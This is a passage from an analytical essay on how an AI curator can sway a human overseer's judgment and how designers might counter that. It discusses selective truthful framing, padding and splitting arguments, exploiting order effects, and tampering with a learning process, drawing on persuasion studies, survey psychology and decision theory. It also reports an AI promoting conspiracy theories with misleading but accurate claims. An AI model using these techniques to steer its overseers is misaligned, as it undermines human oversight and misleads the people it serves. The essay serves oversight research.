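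These results don't establish that an AI is always a more persuasive curator than a person. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found almost no average difference between messages written by models and by people, though results varied widely between studies. Information may also change people's opinions without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that providing facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting people to sign petitions. Hugh only gives a rating, which is closer to stating an attitude than to signing a petition, so the findings about attitudes are probably the relevant ones.

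None of these experiments presented the same claims in different orders, so we can't tell from them whether selection or order matters more. A rough comparison suggests the two effects are similar in size. The 10.6-point effect of the most persuasive strategy is about a tenth of the scale, while order shifted ratings of the trolley cases by between a twentieth and a sixth of the scale. Averaging over orderings addresses only the effect of order, so a curator keeps the influence that comes from selecting the claims.

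### True statements and missing context

Requiring every item on the list to be true would only partly limit a curator. In experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. When GPT-4o argued for the theory with permission to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, belief still rose by 4.6 points.

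Part of this drop came from conversations in which the AI did not try to promote the theory. When it did try, about 64% of the original effect remained despite the instruction. The share of its claims that a fact-checking model rated as clearly false fell from 23% to 6%. Costello and colleagues conclude that the AI could still mislead people by emphasizing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

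A fact-checker who examines the considerations about the buses one by one could miss the same problem, because noticing it requires knowing what the curator left out. For example, it may be true that most of the night buses run nearly empty, but saying so is misleading if the curator omits that the few passengers are hospital staff with no other way home.

### Merging duplicates and giving each side equal room

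The simplest defence against repetition is to merge items that make the same point. If the second favourable argument restates the first, merging them brings the average in the example back to 0.50. But somebody has to decide what counts as the same point. "The clinic would treat people who now go without care" overlaps with "the clinic would relieve the emergency department", but they aren't identical. Keeping them separate could give an average as high as 0.66, and merging them carelessly could discard a real benefit. Whoever merges the items can also bundle the other side's arguments.

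To deal with splitting without deciding which items are duplicates, a designer can present each side's arguments as a block and put each block first half the time. The average is then exactly 0.50 however many parts the clinic argument has, both in the belief-adjustment example and for the overseer whose verdict depends only on the first item. But blocks do little against padding. With two full-strength arguments for the cut and one against, they reduce the average only from 0.66 to 0.62. Somebody also has to assign every item to a side, including ones that are hard to place, such as a proposal to run the buses only at weekends.

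Giving each side equal room goes further by limiting both to the same number of items, words or minutes. The AI's lead over the debaters disappeared once the AI was limited, which is encouraging evidence for this approach. But the limited AI still made more claims than the debaters in messages of roughly the same length, so a word limit doesn't guarantee an equal number of claims.

Giving each side equal room can't make their cases equally strong, nor should it. If each side has two arguments and all four have a strength of 0.6, the average verdict is 0.50. If the second argument against the cut has a strength of only 0.2, the average is 0.60, which seems right if the case against really is weaker. The greater risk is false balance, because a limit of one argument per side would hide the difference between a proposal with nine good arguments in its favour and one with a single good argument.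 The designer has to judge how much room the subject needs, and how to divide it when there are more than two options.

### Letting opponents choose

The designer could instead let supporters of the cut choose the arguments for it and opponents choose the arguments against. Nobody then has to be impartial, and each side has a reason to supply what the other leaves out. The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that an answer from the other side can have a large effect. After standard GPT-4o had argued for a theory, a second conversation that corrected its false claims reduced belief by 15.4 points, to slightly below where it had started.

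That test was unusually favourable to the reply, because the researchers told participants that the first AI had misled them, and the correction came last. The correction also rebutted false claims, which is easier than rebutting a misleading selection of true ones. In an order-averaged procedure, replies also bring back precedence constraints, since each reply must follow the argument it answers. If the overseer shows recency, these constraints favour whichever side replies last. The designer therefore has to decide how many replies to allow and who makes the last one.

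Opponents also need similar ability, since the stronger advocate tended to win in Suttle and Lillis's legal appeals. If a well-funded clinic has a better AI than a group of night workers, letting both sides choose their arguments may transfer the curator's influence to the clinic. Both sides may also leave out the same thing. For example, the clinic and the bus company may both have reasons not to mention that a cheap minibus service could replace the night buses. Somebody has to decide who can take part, and whether anyone should speak for people who can't speak for themselves, such as future patients.

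### A list the curator could not have changed

Armstrong and colleagues describe a more direct way to make a learning process uninfluenceable. If people tell an agent to maximize whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour, the agent can write the reward itself. If they instead tell it to maximize the reward that someone *would have written* had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

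The same device could fix the list of considerations. The designer would define C as the arguments that city staff would have collected if the AI had never existed. The AI could predict that list but not change it. But then the AI couldn't contribute an argument the staff would have missed, and finding such arguments is one of the main reasons to use an AI.

Somebody also has to choose the imaginary situation. In an experiment with the career example, Armstrong and colleagues compared an ordinary learning agent with one that used this device. They specified that the agent would go straight to the mother by default, which made her answer the correct one, but the father's answer would have been correct if they had made him the default. A city would similarly have to decide which staff would have drawn up the list, how long they would have taken, and whom they would have consulted.

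According to the paper, a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running, so the designer has to settle a lot rigorously in advance, including the meaning of ordinary words. For an agent that learns by asking a parent, those words include "asking" and "parent". For an overseer, they include "consideration", "duplicate" and "side", and the designer has to define them before anyone knows which definitions would favour the clinic. If the city later finds that a definition was a mistake, whoever corrects it gets a chance to influence the verdict.

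## Whether order-dependence is noise or part of the overseer's values

Suppose two overseers hear the arguments about cutting the night buses. One is steady and rates the cut at 0.50 whichever order they come in. The other is divided, like the overseer in the belief-adjustment example, and rates it 0.32 after hearing about the clinic first and 0.68 after hearing about the night workers first. Both average 0.50, which is also the rating for leaving the buses alone, so an AI that uses only the averages will treat the two overseers alike.

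If the AI has to decide at once and can't learn anything more, the average may be the best guide it has, and losing the individual verdicts does little harm. The loss matters more if the AI could find something out first. Suppose exactly one of the divided overseer's verdicts is right, and each is equally likely to be the right one. An AI that found out which was right would make the cut if it was 0.68 and keep the buses, at 0.50, if it was 0.32. This averages 0.59, so the information is worth 0.09 with the divided overseer, but nothing with the steady one.

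The gap between the verdicts of 0.32 and 0.68 could be noise around a settled attitude. The overseer could also be making up a judgment on the spot, in which case there might be no answer to which verdict is real. Or the overseer might have learned something from one ordering but not the other.

### Noise around a settled attitude

The most reassuring possibility is that the divided overseer really has an attitude of 0.50, and the order of the arguments distorts each report of it. The psychologists Schwarz and Bohner attribute this interpretation of context effects to Schuman and Presser, who repeated the journalists experiment. If A is the settled attitude and e(p) is the error that ordering p introduces, then:

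**V(p) = A + e(p)**

The average over orderings equals A only if the errors cancel. If A were 0.60, the same two verdicts would have errors of −0.28 and +0.08, and their average would be 0.10 too low.

Political scientists have had a similar debate about people who change their answers from one interview to the next. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, report that when interviewers asked Americans the same questions six months apart, only about half gave the same answers, and about 30% could have done so by chance. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no meaningful opinion and choose almost at random. Christopher Achen replied that people have stable "true attitudes", which appear to fluctuate because survey questions are vague.

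Zaller and Feldman reject both explanations. In their model, most people hold conflicting considerations on most issues. When asked a question, people recall a sample of these considerations and are more likely to recall ones they have thought about recently. They then answer by averaging over the sample.

Suppose 80% of the considerations in someone's head favour the liberal side of an issue. If they answer each time from a single consideration, they will take the liberal side 80% of the time in the long run. Their answers vary, but averaging many of them recovers a stable central tendency. This seems to support order-averaging, although the average of yes-or-no answers also depends on how many considerations come to mind. If the person draws three and goes with the majority, they will take the liberal side about 90% of the time. Ratings are safer because the expected average of the considerations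 drawn is the same however many there are.

A person can have a central tendency on an issue without having a settled attitude, though. To see what people were thinking when they answered, Zaller and Feldman used a survey of 457 people in May 1987 and 360 in June about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Some respondents answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds, while others said what came to mind and then answered. Depending on the issue, 36% to 48% of the first group showed some ambivalence, compared with about 75% of the second.

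One respondent, a teacher, emphatically favoured more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted spending cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education. The teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview. In general, the conflict people expressed in an interview hardly predicted whether their answers would change. The divided overseer may likewise feel sure of 0.32 after one run and equally sure of 0.68 after another, so asking how torn they feel won't reveal that their verdict changes between runs.

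Zaller and Feldman conclude that most opinions have "both a central tendency and a variance". On this view, the two overseers have the same central tendency, and the variance that distinguishes them is part of the divided overseer's opinion. Zaller and Feldman call randomizing the order of survey questions a "patch-up" that keeps the problem from being noticed. But they still think that a president approved of by 55% of Americans has the balance of considerations in his favour, even though the people who approve will differ from one survey to the next. The 0.50 could similarly describe the balance of the overseer's considerations.

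Their model also predicts that ambivalent people should be the most sensitive to question order, and they cite a supporting experiment by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues. Among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it very important, earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points, ranging from 4 on abortion to 36 on defence spending. Earlier questions did not affect other people's answers. A wide spread in an overseer's verdicts across orderings is therefore some evidence that the overseer is torn, and averaging the verdicts discards that information.

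Hugh has hours to think and hears every argument, so chance should have less influence on what he has in mind. Zaller and Feldman expected extra thought to make people's answers more reliable, but it didn't make them more stable from May to June. Among people who knew little about politics, the correlation between their May and June answers on job guarantees was 0.45 with extra thought and 0.68 without it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because only the version without extra thought gave people an easy way to say they had no interest in the issue, which removed many with weak opinions. But the psychologist Timothy Wilson had also found that asking people for reasons can make their stated attitudes less reliable. He argued that people asked for reasons give too much weight to thoughts and too little to feelings, and three hours of argument might have the same effect on Hugh.

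Some attitudes do seem to be settled. Fazio (2007), in *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, argues that people store at least some of them in memory, and Zaller later acknowledged that his own model overlooks attitudes that are harder to shape. Someone who has driven a night bus for twenty years may have a settled attitude to the cut, but then the order of two arguments probably won't change it much. So the idea that order-dependence is noise around a settled attitude is most plausible for people like the steady overseer, whose verdicts hardly need averaging.

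### Making up a judgment on the spot

Many psychologists think that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, bases this conclusion partly on preference reversals, in which two methods of measuring preference that should give the same ranking give opposite ones. In the classic case, people choose a bet with a high chance of a modest prize over a bet with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. Slovic asks in what sense the preferences exist if the ranking depends on the method.

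Daniel Kahneman similarly argued that people's moral feelings are attached to frames, or descriptions of a situation, and that there is no underlying preference for the frames to distort. If so, averaging someone's answers about lives saved and lives lost combines their feelings about the two descriptions, and doesn't uncover a separate feeling about the disease itself.

In *Attitude Construction* (2007), Norbert Schwarz defends this sensitivity to context. Evaluations guide action, so he argues that they should respond to the details of the present situation. He also argues that on-the-spot judgments can explain stable attitudes as well as changeable ones, since someone who works from similar materials on two occasions will tend to reach similar conclusions. The steady overseer may therefore also be forming a new judgment each time and arriving at 0.50 twice.

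If the divided overseer has no attitude to the cut until they finish considering it, the average doesn't measure an existing attitude. It creates a value of 0.50, which the overseer doesn't hold after either ordering. But the same objection applies to acting on a single verdict, since the verdict of 0.68 also didn't exist until the overseer had considered the cut. It also applies to Christiano's whole framework, because reflective approval is a judgment that Hugh would form and may never have held.

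Some ways of forming a judgment are still better than others. An auction produces a price that nobody had in mind beforehand, but buyers can still complain if the seller planted a bidder. A designer could likewise defend order-averaging as a fair procedure for producing a verdict, but they would then have to argue that it is fair and couldn't appeal to its accuracy.

Schwarz's defence of context sensitivity gives the designer little reason to preserve order effects. An overseer who cares more about night buses in winter is responding to something relevant, because waiting at a bus stop is worse in the cold. A random shuffle of the arguments contains no information about buses or clinics, so responding to it doesn't help the overseer evaluate the cut.

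### Whether one verdict is the real one

Armstrong goes further and rejects the search for the real verdict. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, he discusses people whose answers about Communist journalists depended on question order. Some Americans presumably had firm views about press freedom or national security, but he thinks most had weaker versions of both, and the first question made one of them more prominent. He compares asking for these people's real values to asking whether Argentina really won the 1986 World Cup.

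One reader objected that the official records settle whether Argentina won the 1986 World Cup. Those records are authoritative only because everyone agreed to the tournament's rules in advance. People who ask whether Argentina *really* won, perhaps with Maradona's handball against England in mind, want a verdict from some standard beyond those rules. Order-averaging would likewise give the divided overseer rules for reaching an official result of 0.50, but it couldn't show that the overseer really values the cut at 0.50.

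A gap between verdicts can also arise because the overseer's values are underdefined or because they are contradictory. Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, calls values underdefined when people have no strong opinion and the phrasing of a question can lead them to different ones, and contradictory when people hold firm opinions that conflict. He adds that there is no clear line between the two, since underdefined values become contradictory as the opinions get firmer.

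The distinction affects how much harm averaging can do. If the divided overseer has barely thought about buses, almost any reasonable way to decide will do. But if they care deeply about both the patients and the night workers, a rating of 0.50 makes a painful choice look like indifference. The ratings of 0.32 and 0.68 could occur in either case, so an AI would need other evidence to tell which it is, such as how much the overseer would give up to avoid each outcome.

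Armstrong also explains why leaving values unsettled isn't safe. An AI that wants to serve someone with underdetermined values doesn't know what to do. If the designers let later events settle those values, a powerful AI can manipulate the events. Order-averaging avoids both problems where they arise from order, because the designer chooses the rule that settles the verdict in advance. This may be the best argument for order-averaging, and it holds even if the overseer has no hidden attitude for the average to discover.

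Armstrong thinks there will be several safe ways to resolve the same conflict, so the designer has to choose one. For example, he answers the question of whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals their true values by asking, "do you want it to?" If someone's drunk and sober values differ, any decision to accommodate the drunk ones will probably be made sober. A commenter recalled a legend about an ancient people who reconsidered their sober decisions drunk and their drunk decisions sober, and acted only on those that passed both times. An average would give the two states equal weight, which few people would want. Giving orderings equal weight is easier to defend, but it is still a choice the designer makes.

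### When one order is better than another

Order can also affect what an overseer learns. An overseer might first hear about a nurse who took a night job because she could get home by bus, and conclude that a city shouldn't withdraw a service people have built their lives around. When they heard about the clinic, they would notice that nobody has built a life around it yet. If they had heard about the clinic first, they might never have thought of this principle. Considering Push before Switch might have a similar effect.

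If one ordering gives the overseer a better understanding of the issue, averaging dilutes the better verdict. A designer who was 80% confident that the overseer understood the issue better after hearing about the night workers first could give the verdict from that ordering a weight of 0.8. The average would then be 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32, or about 0.61, and the AI would make the cut. But this weighting is easy to abuse, because a curator who likes the result of one ordering can always claim that the overseer understands the issue better that way.

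As one check, the designer can write down what the overseer learned and add it to the list of considerations. If the principle about withdrawing services caused the two verdicts to differ, presenting it in every ordering should make them agree. The designer can then average over orderings without losing the insight. If the verdicts still differ, the overseer either learned nothing from the ordering or learned something that is hard to put into words.

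### Why ordinary Bayesian updating ignores order

Probability theory gives a standard for whether order should matter. Suppose the overseer's rating is their probability for H, the hypothesis that the cut would do more good than harm. A Bayesian who becomes certain of evidence E changes their probability for H to P(H | E), the probability they previously gave H on the assumption that E is true. If they then become certain of F, they end at P(H | E and F). In the reverse order, they end at P(H | F and E), which is the same number because "E and F" and "F and E" contain the same information.

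For example, suppose the result of a study of the clinic, E, is four times as likely if H is true as if H is false, and the result of a survey of night workers, F, is four times as likely if H is false as if H is true. Suppose also that E and F are independent given whether H is true. Then E multiplies the odds of H by four and F divides them by four, so they cancel. The table compares this reasoner with the divided overseer.

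| Who | Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Clinic, then night workers | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Bayesian | Night workers, then clinic | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Divided overseer | Clinic, then night workers | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Divided overseer | Night workers, then clinic | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The Bayesian and the overseer respond to the first item in the same way, but the overseer overreacts to the second. By the Bayesian standard, 0.32 and 0.68 are both mistakes, and their average of 0.50 happens to be right. Averaging removes the influence of order but not the overreaction that causes it, so the average would be wrong if both had started at 0.90. The Bayesian would return to 0.90, while the overseer would end at about 0.38 or 0.74, for an average of 0.56.

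The Bayesian result assumes that the order itself isn't evidence. If a doctor always mentions the most serious risk first, a patient who knows this can tell from the order which risk the doctor considers most serious. Shuffling the risks would destroy that information, so the designer should add it in a note.

Bayesian theory also constrains an overseer's values less than their factual beliefs. It implies that their beliefs about how many patients the clinic would treat shouldn't depend on the order of the evidence, but it doesn't determine how much a patient's treatment matters compared with a nurse's journey home.

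### Jeffrey's rule and the dispute about order

Ordinary Bayesian updating needs evidence that a person can state and be certain of. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey pointed out that experience often doesn't provide such evidence. You might hear a voice and become fairly sure that it belongs to the actor John Gielgud and not to Laurence Olivier, but be unable to describe the features that convinced you. Jeffrey didn't think this was irrational. A film about the clinic's patients could affect an overseer similarly, so some of what the overseer learns from an ordering may be impossible to add to the list.

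Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If an experience changes your probability for E without making you certain, then:

**new P(H) = old P(H | E) × new P(E) + old P(H | not E) × new P(not E)**

Let E be the claim that the clinic would treat many people who now go without care, and suppose the overseer starts out 50% confident of E. A film leaves them 80% confident, and a critical report leaves them 30% confident. If they see the film and then read the report, they end at 30%. In the reverse order, they end at 80%. The last item determines their confidence in E, which affects their probability for H.

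Philosophers disagree about whether this is a defect. In 1978 Hartry Field argued that the rule should use what an experience contributes as its input, since the probability someone ends up with also reflects what they believed before. We can measure that contribution by how much the experience multiplies the odds. When the film comes first, it takes the overseer from 50% to 80%, which multiplies the odds of E by 4. When the report comes first, it takes them from 50% to 30%, which multiplies the odds by about 0.43. If the film and the report multiply the odds by these amounts in either order, the overseer always ends at about 63%.

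Lange (2000) defends Jeffrey's rule in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, arguing that reversing the probabilities doesn't reverse the experiences behind them. A report that takes someone from 80% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 0.11, so it must be much stronger evidence against the claim than one that takes them from 50% to 30%. The example above therefore involves two different reports, or at least two different experiences of reading one, so it is unsurprising that the conclusions differ. Carl Wagner argued in 2002 that the problem of order disappears if we represent identical learning by identical changes in the odds rather than identical final probabilities.

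Neither defence has ended the dispute. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that, on Field's version, repeating the same experience would keep raising a person's confidence even if they learned nothing new. By this reasoning, an overseer who watched the film three times would reach 98%. Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, argues that Lange's defence fails in general. She says that if Lange is right, the inputs to Jeffrey's rule are defective in a way that the inputs to ordinary Bayesian updating are not. On her view, the rule is at fault either because the order of its inputs matters or because it has the wrong kind of inputs.

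The dispute raises the question of whether an overseer gets the same information from two runs with the same items in different orders. Suppose the film shows a crowded waiting room and, according to the report, the crew filmed on a day of free vaccinations. Someone who reads the report first will make little of the crowd, while someone who sees the film first will be impressed but should reconsider after reading the report. If they do, the two orderings lead to the same verdict, even though watching the film was a different experience in each.

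At least on factual questions, if the verdicts still differ after the overseer has heard every argument in each order, it therefore usually means that the overseer failed to reconsider something. Letting the overseer revisit the film would help more than averaging, because averaging gives half the weight to a verdict based on a misleading crowd. On questions of value, it is harder to say which of two stable verdicts needs correcting.

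### Carlsmith on averaging between idealized selves

A designer who treats averaging as a choice must still explain why it is better than the alternatives. Carlsmith's doubts about averaging between idealized selves concern circularity as well as indeterminacy. In order-averaging, somebody has to choose the orderings, their weights and the rule for combining the verdicts.

Doing whatever the overseer would want may not settle the question, because the overseer may be as divided about the method as they are about the buses. If the designer appeals to what the overseer would want after reflection, the argument becomes circular, because the designer needs the method to define reflection. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about how to vote to settle it with the best voting procedure.

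It also isn't enough for people to endorse the procedure after going through it. Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash you into maximizing paperclips could probably also make you regard the brainwashing as "seeing the light". An overseer who rates the cut at 0.68 after hearing about the clinic last may similarly insist that the clinic should come last.

However, Carlsmith thinks some of these procedures are worse than others. People who can't agree on how to vote may still unanimously reject a method that makes everyone lose horribly. Some methods of combining verdicts are like this, such as choosing whichever action the overseer rates lowest after every ordering. Letting an unknown curator choose the order is a less extreme case. Until the overseer knows whose side the curator is on, they have good reason to prefer a fixed average, whichever verdict they would eventually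 reach. Once they know that the curator works for the clinic, the version of them that favours the clinic might be happy to let the curator choose the order.

Carlsmith also questions whether people should always defer to their idealized selves. He suggests treating those selves as advisers and accepting that some choices create a person's values instead of discovering them. On this view, the ratings of 0.32 and 0.68 and their average are facts about how the overseer would react, and the overseer still has to decide how to respond to them.

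### Spread and muddle in Yudkowsky's proposal

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggests that an AI should do less when people's wishes are unclear. He measures the lack of clarity in several ways, though he warns that his definitions are provisional. "Spread" means that what someone would want is unpredictable, such as a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. It covers more than the gap between verdicts from different orderings, though an unpredictable order would be one source of it. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana once they had one but would complain indignantly if they didn't get one.

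The divided overseer could easily be muddled in this sense. They give more weight to whatever they hear last, which after any decision will probably be complaints from the people who lost out. If the AI cuts the buses, night workers will complain, and the overseer's rating of the cut will fall towards 0.32. If the AI keeps the buses, patients will complain, and the overseer's rating of the cut will rise towards 0.68. Either way, the overseer will disapprove of what the AI did. The steady overseer won't have this problem, though their average is the same.

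Averaging combines the two ratings into a single number to act on. Yudkowsky instead wants the AI to leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable and wait for people to decide. If spread and muddle are too great, a young AI "does not guess" but leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or else suspends itself or shuts down.

Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. An AI that followed this principle would not cut the buses for an overseer this divided if the average verdict were only just above 0.5. But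 the principle favours whatever already exists, and patients who have no clinic could fairly object that it counts their needs for less than an existing bus route.

Yudkowsky gives another reason not to assume that the answer lies between the verdicts someone reaches now. A person might be unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. Further reflection can therefore reduce spread by leading to a new answer that averaging the current ones would not produce. An overseer who thought more about the buses might similarly stop hesitating between the cut and the status quo, and ask for a minibus service. Yudkowsky notes that wanting to be a better person can also increase spread, if someone is unsure what kind of person to become.

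### Asking the overseer to settle the conflict

The AI could also show the divided overseer both verdicts and ask them to decide, which gives them information they could hardly get by themselves. The teacher Zaller and Feldman describe expressed both opinions within a month and apparently noticed no conflict.

The overseer's explanation could help show why the verdicts differ. They might say they had forgotten about the clinic by the end of one run, which would suggest an error. They might recognise a principle that occurred to them in only one run, and the designer could then add it to the list. Or they might say that both verdicts still seem reasonable, in which case a compromise or an agreed tie-breaker would suit them better than more arguments.

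If the AI presents the conflict only as the figures 0.32 and 0.68, the overseer may settle on the average, 0.50, without thinking further about the buses. It would be better to show the overseer the reasons they gave in each run and leave out the ratings. A curator shouldn't write the summary, because they could easily make one set of reasons sound more thoughtful than the other.

The new verdict may also depend on order, which leads to the regress that Bernheim and Rangel describe. An overseer who is prone to recency effects may favour whichever set of reasons they read last. If they can't ignore the tension, they may also resolve it through emotion and social pressure instead of principle.

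Whether the regress is a serious problem depends on how quickly the gap shrinks. If each round cuts the gap to a third, it falls from 0.36 to 0.12, then to 0.04, then to about 0.01. The designer could stop after two or three rounds and average over the little order-dependence that is left. If the gap stays at 0.36, more rounds are pointless. The gap may not shrink, since extra thought didn't stabilize the answers in Zaller and Feldman's study.

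The gap may also shrink because the overseer is bored or wants to seem consistent, so a smaller gap doesn't prove success. But even an imperfect second verdict has an advantage over the average, because the overseer gives it knowing that their judgment depends on order and can take this into account. On Carlsmith's view, the overseer is deciding what to value, so their verdict doesn't need to match a hidden true rating.

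An AI that makes thousands of decisions a day can't ask a real overseer about every conflict. It could consult a predicted overseer instead, but then the designer would have to trust the model's prediction of how a person would respond to learning that their verdicts were inconsistent. The designer could also ask the real overseer once, in advance, how to handle such conflicts. The overseer might choose averaging for minor decisions and ask to be consulted on anything that would leave people without a way home. Their answer may depend on the order in which they hear the options, so the designer should randomize it. Asking before anyone knows which cases will come up also makes it hard for a curator to tell which order would help the clinic.
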